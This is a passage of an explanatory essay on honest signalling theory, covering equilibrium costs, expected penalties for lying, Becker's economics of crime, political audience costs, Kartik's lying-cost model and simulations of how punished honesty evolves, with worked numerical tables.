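A series expansion describes a function near one point. Számadó and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions predict marginal changes near the equilibrium but not the costs of signals further away. A full test of honesty has to compare the honest signal with every other signal, as the equilibrium conditions in *One problem, too many solutions* do.

A large lie can benefit a signaller even when a small one doesn't. Suppose that each unit of overstatement brings a gain of 1, and that the first 0.1 units cost 2 per unit while any further overstatement costs nothing. Overstating by 0.1 then gains 0.1 and costs 0.2, a net loss of 0.1, but overstating by 1 gains 1 for the same cost, a net gain of 0.8. Chisausky and colleagues note that marginal cost and marginal benefit can be equal at several points, and that the equilibrium is the one with the highest net benefit.

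Honest signalling must also do at least as well as silence, which limits how much an honest signal can cost. In the begging model, suppose that silence is free and that a silent chick still gets the best-fed chick's ration. The hungriest chick then gains 0.25, before subtracting the cost of begging, if it begs honestly instead of staying silent. If honest begging cost it 0.30, it would do better to stay silent, even if the slope and curvature around the honest signal were exactly right.

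The ceiling is lower for less hungry chicks. It is about 0.13 for a chick in condition 1 and close to zero for one only slightly hungrier than the best fed. In the oscillating example, the cost reaches 0.5 for chicks in condition 1.57, which would gain less than 0.1 by begging. They would beg only if silence were also costly, or if parents gave silent chicks much less food. So ruling out small deviations doesn't limit the equilibrium cost, but the cost can't exceed what the signaller gains over its best alternative.

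### The two assumptions behind positive costs

Most models of costly signalling find a positive equilibrium cost. Számadó and colleagues trace this to two assumptions that modellers add to the conditions for honesty:

- A stronger signal always costs more than a weaker one.
- Signallers of the lowest quality don't signal and pay nothing.

Together, these assumptions imply that every honest signaller above the lowest quality bears some cost, provided that staying silent is as costless for them as it is for the lowest-quality signaller. The general argument for honesty doesn't require these assumptions. Számadó and colleagues therefore argue that Grafen overgeneralised when he concluded that any signal of quality must be a handicap.

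The two assumptions determine whether the cost of honest signals is positive, but not how large it is. Lachmann and colleagues satisfied both and still made the cost arbitrarily small. The shared begging schedule also satisfies both, but its honest signals have substantial costs.

The assumption about the lowest-quality signaller sets where cost starts on the equilibrium path. The condition for honesty determines only how fast cost must change along that path. Bergstrom and colleagues used a vector-field method to find separating equilibria. A vector field can be pictured as a map with a small arrow at every combination of quality and signal, and a solution is a curve that follows the arrows. Many curves follow them, and fixing the lowest-quality signaller's signal selects one.

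It makes sense to start that signaller at its least costly signal, because receivers in a separating equilibrium already know that it has the lowest quality. It gains nothing from a costlier signal unless receivers would treat it even worse for sending a weaker one. It is less obvious that the least costly signal is no signal. A chick can stay silent and a dealer can choose not to advertise, but a bird that signals with its tail can't do without one.

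Rising costs are plausible for calls, because louder calls use more energy and predators can hear them from farther away. They are less plausible for traits that have another use. Chisausky and colleagues give the example of barn swallows, whose females judge males partly by their long outer tail feathers. The best tail length for flight is intermediate, and it is longer for better males, so a tail that is too short is also costly.

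For honesty to be free, costs must also rise sharply as soon as a signal exaggerates, and an animal's anatomy can sometimes make this happen. Biologists use the term "index" for a signal that an animal supposedly can't fake, such as the depth of a red deer's roar, which depends on the length of its neck. Chisausky and colleagues doubt that most indices are unfakable. A stag could grow a longer neck without becoming a better fighter, but it would probably lose far more in other ways than it gained by sounding large. They treat this loss as an ordinary cost of cheating that happens to be very high. Punishment could also make costs rise sharply.

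### Signallers with different natural optima

*A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) drops the assumption that stronger signals always cost more. Each male in the model has a trait, such as a tail, with a best size for purposes other than signalling. Higher-quality males have a larger best size, so females can use the trait as a cue even before males exaggerate it. A male loses fitness if his trait is larger or smaller than his best size. The crucial quantity is β, the slope of best size against quality.

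Once females prefer larger traits, every male above the lowest quality exaggerates his trait by an amount that depends on β. If β is large, a poor male would have to grow a trait far larger than suits him to copy a better male, so better males need little exaggeration to distinguish themselves. They have to exaggerate much more if β is small, because copying then does a poor male little harm.

Biernaskie and colleagues suggest measuring β in units where the strength of female preference and the tolerance for a badly sized trait both equal 1. Their equations then give the following values for high-quality males. The percentages are calculated from their fitness function.

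| β | Exaggeration beyond the male's best size | Fitness lost through exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5% |

Signals are honest in every row. The cost is low where males differ sharply in what suits them and very high where they barely differ. The high-cost case is close to the problem with the shared begging schedule. Biernaskie and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis to test, that barn swallows' tails may have started with a steep slope and peacocks' tails with a shallow one.

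The percentages compare each male's fitness with his fitness at his own best size. In the third row, a male three units above the lowest quality has a best size six units larger than the lowest-quality male's. He loses 12% by exaggerating, but he would lose nearly all his fitness by shrinking the trait to that male's size. His honest signal is therefore costly by the first comparison but beneficial by the second.

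The same contrast holds for the hungriest chick in the begging mixture. Its honest request has a cost of −0.23 relative to silence, but this is about 0.01 more than the cost of its lowest-cost request. Chisausky and colleagues describe such a gap as the benefit moving the signal slightly up the cost curve.

### Costs or trade-offs

Biernaskie and colleagues concluded that low-cost and high-cost signals belong on one continuum, within a general theory of costly signalling. They accept that honest signallers may bear almost no cost, but they think the theory's name still fits because the prohibitive cost of a false signal keeps signals honest at both ends of the continuum.

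In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó and colleagues want to drop the name and the theory, and to explain honesty by trade-offs instead. They define a cost as something lost. A trade-off is a relation between two quantities in which increasing one reduces the other. Both quantities can be benefits, such as survival and mating success in Grafen's model, whose equation has no separate cost term.

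They criticise "costly signalling" on several grounds. Biologists still confuse it with the handicap principle. The term emphasises marginal costs, but the models depend just as much on marginal benefits, so "beneficial signalling" would be as good a name and as misleading. Many of the models add costs and benefits, as economists do, which they consider unrealistic for most of biology. They also think research on costly signalling has neglected deception, which they expect where the trade-offs that keep signals honest disappear.

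Their most practical complaint is that researchers often measure the energy an animal spends on a signal and treat it as a loss of fitness, when it may be an investment that raises fitness overall. Building a theory around the word "cost" makes this mistake easier to make.

The new vocabulary doesn't change the equations, though. The model by Biernaskie and colleagues predicts the same tail length whether we say that a longer tail has a marginal cost in flight or that it trades flight against mating success. Számadó and colleagues also claim that trade-offs that differ between signallers are both necessary and sufficient for honesty under a conflict of interest. But differing trade-offs aren't always sufficient. In the two-signal game, with costs of 8 and 9 and a benefit of 10, the trade-offs differ, but both kinds of signaller send the strong signal. The difference has to be large enough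 to make them choose different signals.

In response to earlier criticism of handicaps, Chisausky and colleagues reject the handicap principle as a claim about all honest signals. They still defend what they call the handicap hypothesis, that some signals are honest because they cost worse signallers more, with honest signallers also bearing substantial costs. They worry that readers of the criticism will think this impossible. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, since Penn and Számadó reserve "handicap hypothesis" for Zahavi's proposal that signals must be costly and reduce survival to be reliable. Chisausky and colleagues regard the balance between low-cost and high-cost honest signals in nature as a question for field and laboratory work.

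*Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* describes how early interpretations tied honesty to substantial equilibrium costs and how the emphasis has since shifted. Even advocates of trade-offs still use the word "cost". In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest while others are deceptive*, Zachar proposes asking what it would cost a person to fake a signal. This cost of cheating includes whatever else that person could have done instead.

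## How detection, error and ability to pay change the result

In the used-car market with spoken claims, honest dealers paid nothing because every false claim led to a lawsuit and no true claim did. Real penalties are less reliable, because a buyer may not notice that a car uses too much fuel, a court may find against an honest dealer, and a dishonest dealer may have no money left to pay. Dealers' claims can remain honest despite some of these failures, but honest dealers may then have to pay something.

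### The expected penalty

Let *V* be what a signaller gains when receivers believe its claim, and *F* the penalty for a claim someone judges false. A false claim brings the penalty with probability *p*, and a true one brings it by mistake with probability *f*. Assume for now that somebody is willing to punish, that a modest claim never brings a penalty, and that a caught cheat still keeps *V*.

A cheat gains *V* and loses *pF* on average, so lying doesn't pay if *pF* ≥ *V*. The product *pF* is the expected penalty, and here it is the whole cost of cheating. An honest signaller also gains *V*, but loses *fF* on average. The smallest penalty that deters cheats is *V*/*p*, which leaves honest signallers with an average loss of

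*fF* = (*f*/*p*)*V*.

The table works this out for *V* = 10 and *f* = 0.01.

| Chance that a false claim brings the penalty (*p*) | Smallest penalty that deters cheats (*F*) | Honest signaller's average loss | Honest signaller's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |

A cheat faces an expected penalty of 10 in every row, so lying is deterred equally, but the equilibrium cost is a hundred times higher in the last row than in the first. If *f* were zero, honest signallers would lose nothing in any row. Poor detection calls for a larger penalty, which makes honesty costly only if honest signallers sometimes receive it by mistake.

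These expected penalties take the place of the signal costs in Hurd's two-signal game. Honest signalling now requires

*pF* ≥ *V* ≥ *fF*,

and a penalty can meet both conditions with room to spare only if *p* is larger than *f*. Once *f* reaches *p*, any penalty large enough to deter cheats also takes away everything that honest signallers gain, so they have no reason to signal. A penalty can also be too large. With *p* at 0.05 and *f* at 0.01, it has to lie between 200 and 1,000. A punisher who doesn't know *V* and plays safe with a penalty of 600 costs honest signallers 6 instead of 2.

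The effect of poor detection on honest signallers depends on why detection is poor. In the table, *f* stays at 0.01 while *p* falls, as it would if investigators got worse at recognising lies but accused honest signallers as often as before. If they instead checked half as many claims, both chances would halve. Going from *p* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.01 to *p* = 0.25 and *f* = 0.005 doubles the necessary penalty from 20 to 40, but honest signallers still lose 0.2 on average. So rarer checks needn't increase honest signallers' average loss, provided that cheats can pay the larger penalty.

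The total loss that a cheat must suffer when caught is *V*/*p*, whether or not the cheat keeps *V*. If the buyer returns the car and gets the money back, the loss of *V* makes up part of that total. The additional penalty then falls from 20 to 10 when *p* is 0.5, but only from 200 to 190 when *p* is 0.05. An honest signaller who is wrongly caught also loses *V*, so its average loss remains (*f*/*p*)*V*.

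### Fewer checks and larger penalties

The same arithmetic underlies the economics of crime. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. In the symbols used here, the expected utility of an offence is

*pU*(*Y* − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*),

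where *Y* is the income from the offence and *U* turns money into utility. The offender keeps *Y* even if convicted. For someone who cares only about average income, the formula reduces to *Y* − *pF*, which is the cheat's calculation above.

For such offenders, halving *p* and doubling *F* leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves money on police and courts. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy would be to bring *p* close to zero and make *F* very large. He thought this saving might explain why Anglo-Saxon countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted few criminals but punished those few severely.

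Becker set out to minimise a loss with three parts: the harm from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them. He included no term for punishing innocent people. Adding one may greatly change which policy minimises the loss. Cutting *p* from 0.5 to 0.05 saves money on investigators, but if *f* stays at 0.01, it raises every honest signaller's average loss from 0.2 to 2.

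Attitudes to risk also affect how large the penalty must be. Becker cited estimates for seven felonies in which offenders usually responded more to a change in the probability of conviction than to an equal percentage change in the punishment. In his model, this implies that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments in the data. When a penalty is large but rare, *pF* overstates how much it deters people who like risk and understates how much it deters people who dislike it.

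Suppose, for example, that a signaller starts with 250 and values money by its square root, a common way to represent dislike of risk. With *V* at 10 and *p* at 0.05, a penalty of about 163 is enough to deter lying, compared with 200 for someone who cares only about the average outcome. But dislike of risk doesn't change the share of their gain that honest signallers lose. If honest and dishonest signallers have the same wealth and attitude to risk, then under the smallest penalty that deters lying, honest signallers always lose a fraction *f*/*p* of the utility they gain from being believed, which is a fifth in this example.

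### Signallers with little to lose

Let *W* be the most that a signaller can lose. If *W* is less than *V*/*p*, no penalty can deter it from lying. With *V* at 10 and *p* at 0.05, a signaller with 150 to lose faces an expected penalty of at most 7.5, so it gains at least 2.5 on average by lying. Raising the official penalty makes no difference. Only better detection can deter this signaller, by raising *p* to at least *V*/*W*, or about 0.067. A legal maximum on fines limits deterrence in the same way, even for wealthy signallers.

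A prison term can deter someone who couldn't pay a fine, because people can lose things other than money. Becker converted prison terms into money by adding lost earnings to the value that prisoners place on their freedom and consumption. He noted that the same term generally costs more to people who could earn more outside. People can also lose a good reputation, but a dealer who plans to leave town next month may put little value on it.

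A few signallers with little to lose can make honesty less valuable for everyone else. Suppose that half of all signallers have high quality, and that one in five of the low-quality ones has only 150 to lose. A penalty of 200 deters the other low-quality signallers but not these. In the resulting hybrid equilibrium, all the high-quality signallers and a fifth of the low-quality ones make the strong claim, so it is true five times out of six. If receivers reward claims in proportion to the chance that they are true, a strong claim brings 8.3 instead of 10. High-quality signallers therefore lose 1.7, in addition to the 2 they already lose to mistaken penalties.

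### Claims that are hard to check

Lachmann and colleagues used the chance of detection to predict which signals would be costly to produce. A peahen can't check a male's genetic quality before she mates, because it shows only in the survival and fertility of her offspring. She can't punish a false signal either, so any cost that keeps his tail honest has to come from growing and carrying it. A sparrow's throat patch, or badge, advertises fighting ability. Another bird can check that ability by coming closer or, at worst, by starting a fight, so such a signal can cost almost nothing to produce.

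They therefore expected cheap signals where interests coincide or where receivers can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere. For people, they predicted costly signals in one-off dealings, in claims about unverifiable properties, and wherever the expected gain from deception exceeds the expected punishment (*V* > *pF*).

Cheats can also lower the chance of detection. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, describes how speakers phrase risky messages so that they can later deny having meant them. A driver who wants to bribe a police officer might wonder aloud whether to take care of the ticket on the spot. A corrupt officer will understand the offer, but an honest one will find it hard to prove that the driver made one. The driver has lowered *p* without giving up much of *V*. Marsili argues that reposting on social media works similarly because a repost can persuade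 readers almost as well as an original post, but its sender can disown it.

Hedging lowers the gain from lying as well as the penalty. According to Marsili, a speaker who says "maybe" persuades people less than one who says "certainly", but also damages their reputation less if the statement proves false. If hedging cuts *V* and *F* in the same proportion, the temptation to lie stays the same relative to the penalty. People also treat honest mistakes more leniently than lies, which reduces the expected penalty for honest speakers who turn out to be wrong.

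### Misread signals

Honest signallers can also suffer when receivers misread their signals. Lachmann and colleagues pointed out that when receivers impose the cost, they base it on the signal they think was sent. If sparrows often misread one another's badges, they will have costly fights even if every badge is honest.

Lachmann and colleagues illustrated this with two graphs. In the first, receivers make no mistakes and punish only exaggeration, so the cost curve has a kink at the true value and honest signals have no cost, much as in the toy model. This one-sided penalty is plausible because a buyer who is told a car does 10 miles to the gallon and later finds it does 20 has little reason to be angry.

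In the second graph, receivers' perceptions are normally distributed around the actual signal, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Receivers therefore sometimes mistake an honest signal for an exaggerated one and punish it. Each signal's expected cost is an average over all the ways receivers might perceive it. This averaging rounds off the kink in the cost curve at the honest signal, which raises the equilibrium cost.

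Suppose, as an invented example, that each unit of perceived quality is worth 1 to the signaller and each unit of perceived exaggeration brings a penalty of 2. If errors in perception have a standard deviation of 0.2, an honest signal looks exaggerated half the time, though usually not by much, and its expected penalty is about 0.16. The marginal cost at the truth is half of 2, or 1, which equals the marginal benefit, so telling the truth is still the best choice. Marginal cost changes by at most about 4 for each unit of signal, so the earlier lower bound, *m*²/(2*M*), is 0.125. Halving the standard deviation halves the expected penalty to 0.08.

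If receivers instead impose a penalty of 10 per unit, signallers understate their quality by about 0.26 as a safety margin, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.09. Receivers who know this can add the margin back, so they still judge quality correctly on average. Harsher punishment can therefore make honest signallers better off in this example by making them more cautious. In the earlier all-or-nothing case, an honest signaller had no safer claim that would still earn *V*, so a larger penalty only hurt it.

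Lachmann and colleagues expected natural selection to favour precise signals when receivers impose the costs, since precise signals lead to fewer mistaken punishments. They suggested that this was one advantage of language, in which speakers can choose their words carefully and repeat themselves.

### Costs that fall only on those who back down

Political scientists similarly distinguish costs that every signaller bears from costs that honest signallers can avoid. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) asked how a national leader can convince another state that a threat is serious. The leader can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. The leader can also tie hands, for example by making a public threat, so that voters or other domestic audiences will punish the leader for backing down.

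A sunk cost is part of the equilibrium cost, because leaders who mean their threats incur it too. A tied-hands cost resembles a penalty for a false claim, since a leader who follows through doesn't incur it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

Worked examples in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014) show how equilibrium cost differs from the cost of cheating. A challenger can threaten a defender or do nothing, which is worth 0. The challenger gains 10 if the defender gives in to the threat, and loses 10 if the defender resists and the challenger backs down. In a war, a tough challenger loses 1 and a weak one loses 12, so only the tough one would fight rather than back down.

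Suppose first that a challenger must mobilise to make the threat, which costs a tough challenger 5 and a weak one 11. A weak challenger would lose 1 even if the defender gave in, so it stays out. The defender therefore gives in to any challenger that mobilises, and a tough challenger gains 5. If mobilising costs the weak challenger only 7, a successful bluff gains it 3, and the separating equilibrium no longer exists. The weak challenger then bluffs either always or some of the time, depending on how likely the defender initially thinks the challenger is to be tough.

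Now suppose the threat is public and a challenger that backs down loses 16 instead of 10. A weak challenger would rather fight and lose 12 than back down. The defender loses 10 by giving in, 12 by fighting a weak challenger and 15 by fighting a tough one, so it gives in to both. The threat is credible, and because neither challenger has to back down, neither loses anything by making it. But the defender learns nothing about which challenger it faces.

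Unlike a penalty for lying about quality, tying hands can make a claim true, because a leader who wouldn't otherwise have fought now will. The risk of a lawsuit doesn't improve the fuel economy of a car already on a used-car dealer's lot. Both mechanisms can make words believable at no equilibrium cost, but only the penalty for lying depends on receivers learning something that was already a fact.

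Evidence from international disputes suggests that the commitment effect is large. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* fitted a model to monthly dispute records from 1993 to 2007. Raising a country's audience costs encouraged it to start disputes in 81% of pairs of countries, counting each pair once in each direction. The estimates depend on the model, but they fit the idea that a larger penalty for backing down can lead to more threats, because opponents expect the country to stand firm.

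Real signals often mix the two kinds of cost. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation is a sunk cost but also ties the state's hands, because it raises the state's chance of winning a war. Bluffing is then possible in equilibrium, unlike in models that treat each kind of cost separately.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classified costs by when signallers incur them and whether the costs depend on what signallers do later. This adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's classification.

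| | Paid whatever the signaller does later | Depends on whether the signaller follows through |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the time of the signal | Sunk cost | Reducible cost, which the signaller can recover by following through |
| Paid later | Instalment cost, such as the upkeep of a foreign base | Tied-hands cost |

A refundable deposit is a reducible cost, and it helps with signallers who would spend or hide their money before a penalty fell due. In the first example, a deposit of 200 would ensure that a cheat could pay. An honest signaller would get it back 99 times out of 100, and so would lose 2 on average, plus whatever the money could have earned in the meantime. But a deposit can't help an honest signaller who doesn't have 200. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost could make a threat more credible when they were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low.

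### When small lies are almost free

In the calculations with *p* and *F*, a claim was either true or false. Penalties for exaggeration may instead grow with the size of the lie, starting from almost nothing. The economist Navin Kartik studied this case in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009). In his model, a signaller has a quality between 0 and 1 and makes a claim with a literal meaning, such as "my quality is 0.7". It wants the receiver to think its quality is higher than it is. The cost of lying increases faster and faster with the size of the lie, and is scaled by a number *k*. This cost might come from random audits, the work of falsifying records or a dislike of lying.

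Kartik found that almost every signaller exaggerates. Receivers expect this and discount what they hear, so on average exaggeration doesn't fool them. But they would also discount the claims of a signaller who told the literal truth, and so underestimate its quality. Signallers therefore bear the cost of exaggerating in order to be assessed accurately. Kartik gives the example of stock analysts whose firms also do business with the companies the analysts rate. These analysts tend to inflate their recommendations, and in the model their clients would expect this and discount them.

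The discount can't work all the way up the scale, because nobody can claim more than 1. Signallers of fairly high quality already need a claim close to 1 to distinguish themselves from those just below, which leaves the best signallers no higher claim to make. So low-quality signallers separate, while the highest-quality ones bunch at 1. This bunching shrinks as *k* rises but never disappears completely. If the scale had no upper limit, full separation would be possible.

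The table shows what Kartik's equations imply in a simple case. Qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to choose a response equal to the signaller's quality, the signaller wants a response 0.1 higher, and each loses the square of the difference between the actual response and the one it wants. The cost of lying is *k* times the square of the exaggeration.

| *k* | Exaggeration by a signaller of quality 0.5 | Cost to that signaller | Extra cost of claiming another 0.1 | Qualities that bunch on the top claim |
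|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.019 | 0.024 | Above 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.030 | Above 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.060 | Above 0.96 |

As *k* rises, cheating costs more, but signallers bear a lower cost at equilibrium because they exaggerate less. Signallers near the top of the quality range all make the same top claim, so that claim doesn't count as honest, though lower claims still do. With *k* at 1, the receiver treats signallers of quality 0.87 and 1 alike, as if both had a quality of about 0.93.

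Signallers exaggerate because the first small lie carries almost no penalty. With *k* at 1, a signaller that overstates its quality by 0.01 gains about 0.0019 if the receiver believes it, against an expected penalty of only 0.0001. If the expected penalty were instead 0.2 for each unit of exaggeration, starting from the first, no lie would be worth telling, and every signaller, including those of the highest quality, could state its true quality without penalty.

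If the chance of detection were fixed, a large enough penalty proportional to the size of the lie would have this shape. But small lies are often harder to detect than large ones. If the chance of detection and the penalty both grow in proportion to the size of the lie, the expected penalty grows with its square, as in the table, so everyone has a reason to exaggerate a little.

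## Whether punished honesty evolves, and who does the punishing

A penalty deters lying only if somebody imposes it. A court may punish a used-car dealer for lying, but most human lies never reach court, and birds have no equivalent institution. Even if punishment could keep a population honest, the population might never have become honest in the first place. A proof that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't establish who would punish liars or whether honesty would evolve. Carl Bergstrom, who helped to prove that honest signals can be cost-free, told Quanta Magazine (2013) that identifying a stable strategy doesn't establish that evolution can reach it.

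### Peacocks and sparrows

Lachmann and colleagues based their prediction about which signals will have low costs on two birds. A rival can check what a sparrow's throat patch, or bib, advertises by fighting him, but a peahen can't check what a peacock's tail advertises before she mates. The bib costs almost nothing beyond what it takes to convey the message, which biologists call the efficacy cost. They call such signals conventional because their form has no necessary link to their meaning. A low-cost signal of a quality that can't be checked, sent between animals with conflicting interests, would count against the prediction.

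Birds check a bib by starting a fight, though, so if they checked every bib, bibs would prevent no fights. A bib is useful only if birds usually believe it, so checks have to be rare but still frequent enough, given the penalty, that bluffers don't benefit overall. Lachmann and colleagues meant the two birds as idealised cases and called the sparrow example "somewhat contentious". Experiments on live sparrows and wasps provide evidence on whether animals punish bluffers.

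The source of the cost may also affect how long a signal stays honest. Natural selection favours any peacock that can grow the same tail at lower cost. If such improvements spread to poor-quality males, they reduce the cost of cheating, and a series of them could plausibly destroy the signal's value. A sparrow can't evolve a less costly bib in this way, because the main cost of a false bib is an attack by other sparrows. Only receivers can lower that cost, and Lachmann and colleagues thought receivers would seldom have a reason to do so.

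### Why listeners have to do the punishing in language

Human language is more like the bib than the tail. Saying that a car does 30 miles to the gallon takes no more effort than saying it does 20, and the sounds have no natural connection to fuel economy. This led some researchers to dismiss Zahavi's handicap argument as irrelevant to language, since production costs can't keep a signal honest if every signal costs the same to produce.

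Lachmann and colleagues replied that signals need not be costly to produce, given the proof that honesty can be free. Listeners can impose the cost of cheating by punishing lies told in any words they understand. Punishment can also start abruptly once a claim exceeds the truth, and a cost function with that shape keeps the cost of honesty low. For example, buyers punish a dealer who overstates a car's fuel economy but not one who understates it, because they object to falsehoods that harm them rather than to all falsehoods.

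Production costs would also make it very hard to build sentences out of words. In an example from Lachmann and colleagues, a man asks a sympathetic kinsman for food in a language of six words. He names a food (goat, rabbit or apple) and then a number (one, two or three), which allows nine requests. If each word had its own production cost, the extra cost of saying "two" instead of "one" would have to be high enough to stop a family that needs one goat from asking for two.

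If a second goat is worth 10 to a family that doesn't need it, "two" must cost at least 10 more than "one" to deter a dishonest request. But if a second apple is worth only 2 to a family that needs it, nobody will ask for two apples. Adjusting the cost of "apple" doesn't help, because it changes the cost of "apple, one" and "apple, two" by the same amount. The kinsman can avoid the problem by punishing whole requests, penalising "goat, two" when the family needed one goat and leaving "apple, two" free for a family that needs two apples. Lachmann and colleagues concluded that a signalling system can combine words freely only if it separates what a signal means from what keeps it honest.

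Language also makes punishment cheaper to organise. A cheated buyer can tell the neighbours, and the dealer then loses customers he has never met.

### Who punishes the liars

Lachmann and colleagues called this account of language a sketch. They said it lacked a formal model of how arbitrary meanings arise and how social enforcement keeps them stable, and an explanation of why individuals would go on enforcing.

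The second gap is serious because punishing usually has a cost for the punisher. A sparrow that attacks a bluffer may get hurt, and a buyer who sues has to pay a lawyer. Other receivers benefit if the bluffer stops, whether or not they helped. Each therefore does best to leave the punishing to others, and if they all do so, lying becomes worthwhile again. This also weakens the argument that receivers have no reason to lower the cost of a false signal, because not punishing lets them avoid a fight, even if they gain nothing from the lower cost itself.

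Once punishment has deterred all lying, whether a bird would punish a liar no longer affects its fitness, so selection stops maintaining the willingness to punish. It can then dwindle by chance until lying becomes advantageous. If a few liars remain, birds that punish them do worse than birds that don't, unless punishing also benefits the punisher.

In *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, Silk, Kaldor and Boyd (2000) analysed a model in which low-cost signals can evolve despite conflicting interests, provided the same individuals interact repeatedly. Punishment can then have a very low cost. As Chisausky and colleagues note, receivers might simply ignore a liar's future signals.

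For example, a lie might gain the signaller 10 once, while being believed might be worth 2 at each later meeting. If the receiver always detects the lie and ignores the signaller from then on, the signaller loses 2 per meeting. Lying then brings no net gain if the signaller expects at least five more meetings. The receiver loses nothing by ignoring a liar who would have lied again, but it misses true information if the liar would have reformed.

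### Punishment that pays

Punishers who profit from punishing also need no other motive. Clark and Kimbrough (2017) simulated this case in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*. They took inspiration from paper wasps, whose facial markings advertise how aggressive they are, but didn't intend to model real wasps.

Their simulation has 3,000 agents in three castes of roughly equal size. Top-caste agents are the most aggressive and start with 100 units of resources, middle-caste agents start with 75 and bottom-caste agents with 50. Each agent has a fixed signal of caste membership, and at the start 85% of agents signal falsely. An agent that signals a higher caste than its own may scare off rivals, while one that signals a lower caste may lure weaker rivals into a fight.

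At each step, the program picks an agent and a random opponent. The agent sees the opponent's signal and either fights or flees at a small cost. The agent from the higher caste wins, and if both belong to the same caste, the richer one wins. A bottom-caste winner takes 25% of an honest loser's resources but 50% of a liar's. A middle-caste winner takes 50% or 75%, and a top-caste winner takes 75% or 100%. Winners of every caste therefore take 25 percentage points more from a liar than from an honest loser.

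When an agent's resources fall below a tenth of their starting level, a new agent of the same caste replaces it. The program draws two agents at random from that caste, and the new agent copies the signalling strategy of the richer one. Clark and Kimbrough ran each setting 30 times for two million steps, then did the same with weaker punishment.

| Setting | Extra share a liar loses when beaten | Bottom caste | Middle caste | Top caste |
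|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 25 points | Lying nearly disappears, but slowly | Lying disappears | Lying nearly disappears |
| Half | 12.5 points | Some lying remains, with large differences between runs | Lying disappears | About a third still lie |
| One tenth | 2.5 points | About 85% lie for most of the run, then a modest fall | Lying declines but persists | No change |

Punishment that benefits the punisher can turn a population of mostly liars into one that is almost entirely honest, but the change took severe penalties and a long time. The agents' position in the hierarchy also mattered. When Clark and Kimbrough simulated societies with only one caste, lying declined in almost the same way among middle-caste agents as among top-caste agents.

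Lying probably lasts in the top caste because few agents can punish it. A top-caste agent loses only to others of its caste, who make up about a third of its opponents, and it beats about half of those, so it would lose about one fight in six if it never fled. Top-caste agents can't bluff, because they have no higher caste to claim. The lies that persist among them are understatements, which the earlier models of honest signalling treated as harmless or self-defeating.

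The results for the lightest setting are weaker evidence than they look, because Clark and Kimbrough scaled down the starting resources, the cost of fleeing and the share that honest losers forfeit along with the punishment. Far fewer agents died as a result, with an average of one top-caste death per run compared with 10,226 at the full setting. Since a caste's signals change only when the program replaces a dead agent, the top caste could hardly have become more honest in two million steps, whatever the cost of lying.

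Clark and Kimbrough also answer only part of the question that Lachmann and colleagues left open. The agents in their simulation don't decide whether to punish, because the rules make every winner take more from a liar. The winner always recognises the lie and is never injured. The simulation therefore shows what happens when punishing is automatic and profitable, but not how it could become so. The result applies better to a buyer who can win damages from a dishonest dealer than to one who can only start a fist-fight.

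### How strategies spread

Other researchers have asked how often a population reaches honesty. In *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, Huttegger and Zollman argue that biologists rely too heavily on equilibrium concepts and should also model how strategies spread.

The standard tool for this is called replicator dynamics. It tracks the share of a population that uses each strategy. A strategy that earns more than the population's average becomes more common, and one that earns less becomes rarer:

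change in share = share × (strategy's payoff − average payoff).

If 20% of signallers use a strategy with a payoff of 1.1 when the average is 1.0, their share grows by 0.2 × 0.1, or two percentage points, in one generation. Nobody has to reason or plan. Signallers and receivers have separate equations, but the payoffs in each depend on the shares in the other. Lying has a higher payoff when more receivers trust signals, and trusting has a lower payoff when more signallers lie.

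An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting mixtures of strategies from which a population evolves to that equilibrium. Researchers estimate its size by trying many random starting mixtures and counting how many lead to each outcome. A stable equilibrium with a small basin is hard to reach, even though a population that reached it would stay there.

### Partly honest populations

Most of this work uses the Sir Philip Sidney game, which John Maynard Smith devised as a simple model of begging. A child is either needy or healthy, and can send a costly signal or stay silent. The parent decides whether to give the child food without being able to see its condition. Parent and child are related, so each also cares somewhat about what happens to the other.

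In this invented example, 30% of children are needy. Food is worth 0.8 to a needy child and 0.4 to a healthy one, and giving it costs the parent 0.3. Parent and child each give the other's gains and losses half weight, so the parent wants to feed only the needy. A healthy child gains 0.4 from food but counts half the parent's loss, or 0.15, so its net gain is 0.25. Full honesty therefore requires a signal that costs at least 0.25, because healthy children will beg falsely if the cost is below that.

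A less costly signal can still carry some information. If begging costs 0.1, the game has a hybrid equilibrium in which every needy child begs and so do 43% of the healthy ones. Out of 100 children, 30 needy and 30 healthy ones beg. Begging therefore raises the parent's estimate that a child is needy from 30% to 50%, while silence shows that the child is healthy. At 50%, the parent does equally well by feeding or refusing, and it feeds 40% of the children that beg, which makes begging and silence equally good for a healthy child.

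| Outcome | Who signals | What parents do | Child's average gain | Parent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Nobody | Feed nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Separating, signal costs 0.25 | All needy children | Feed every child that signals | 0.12 | −0.008 |
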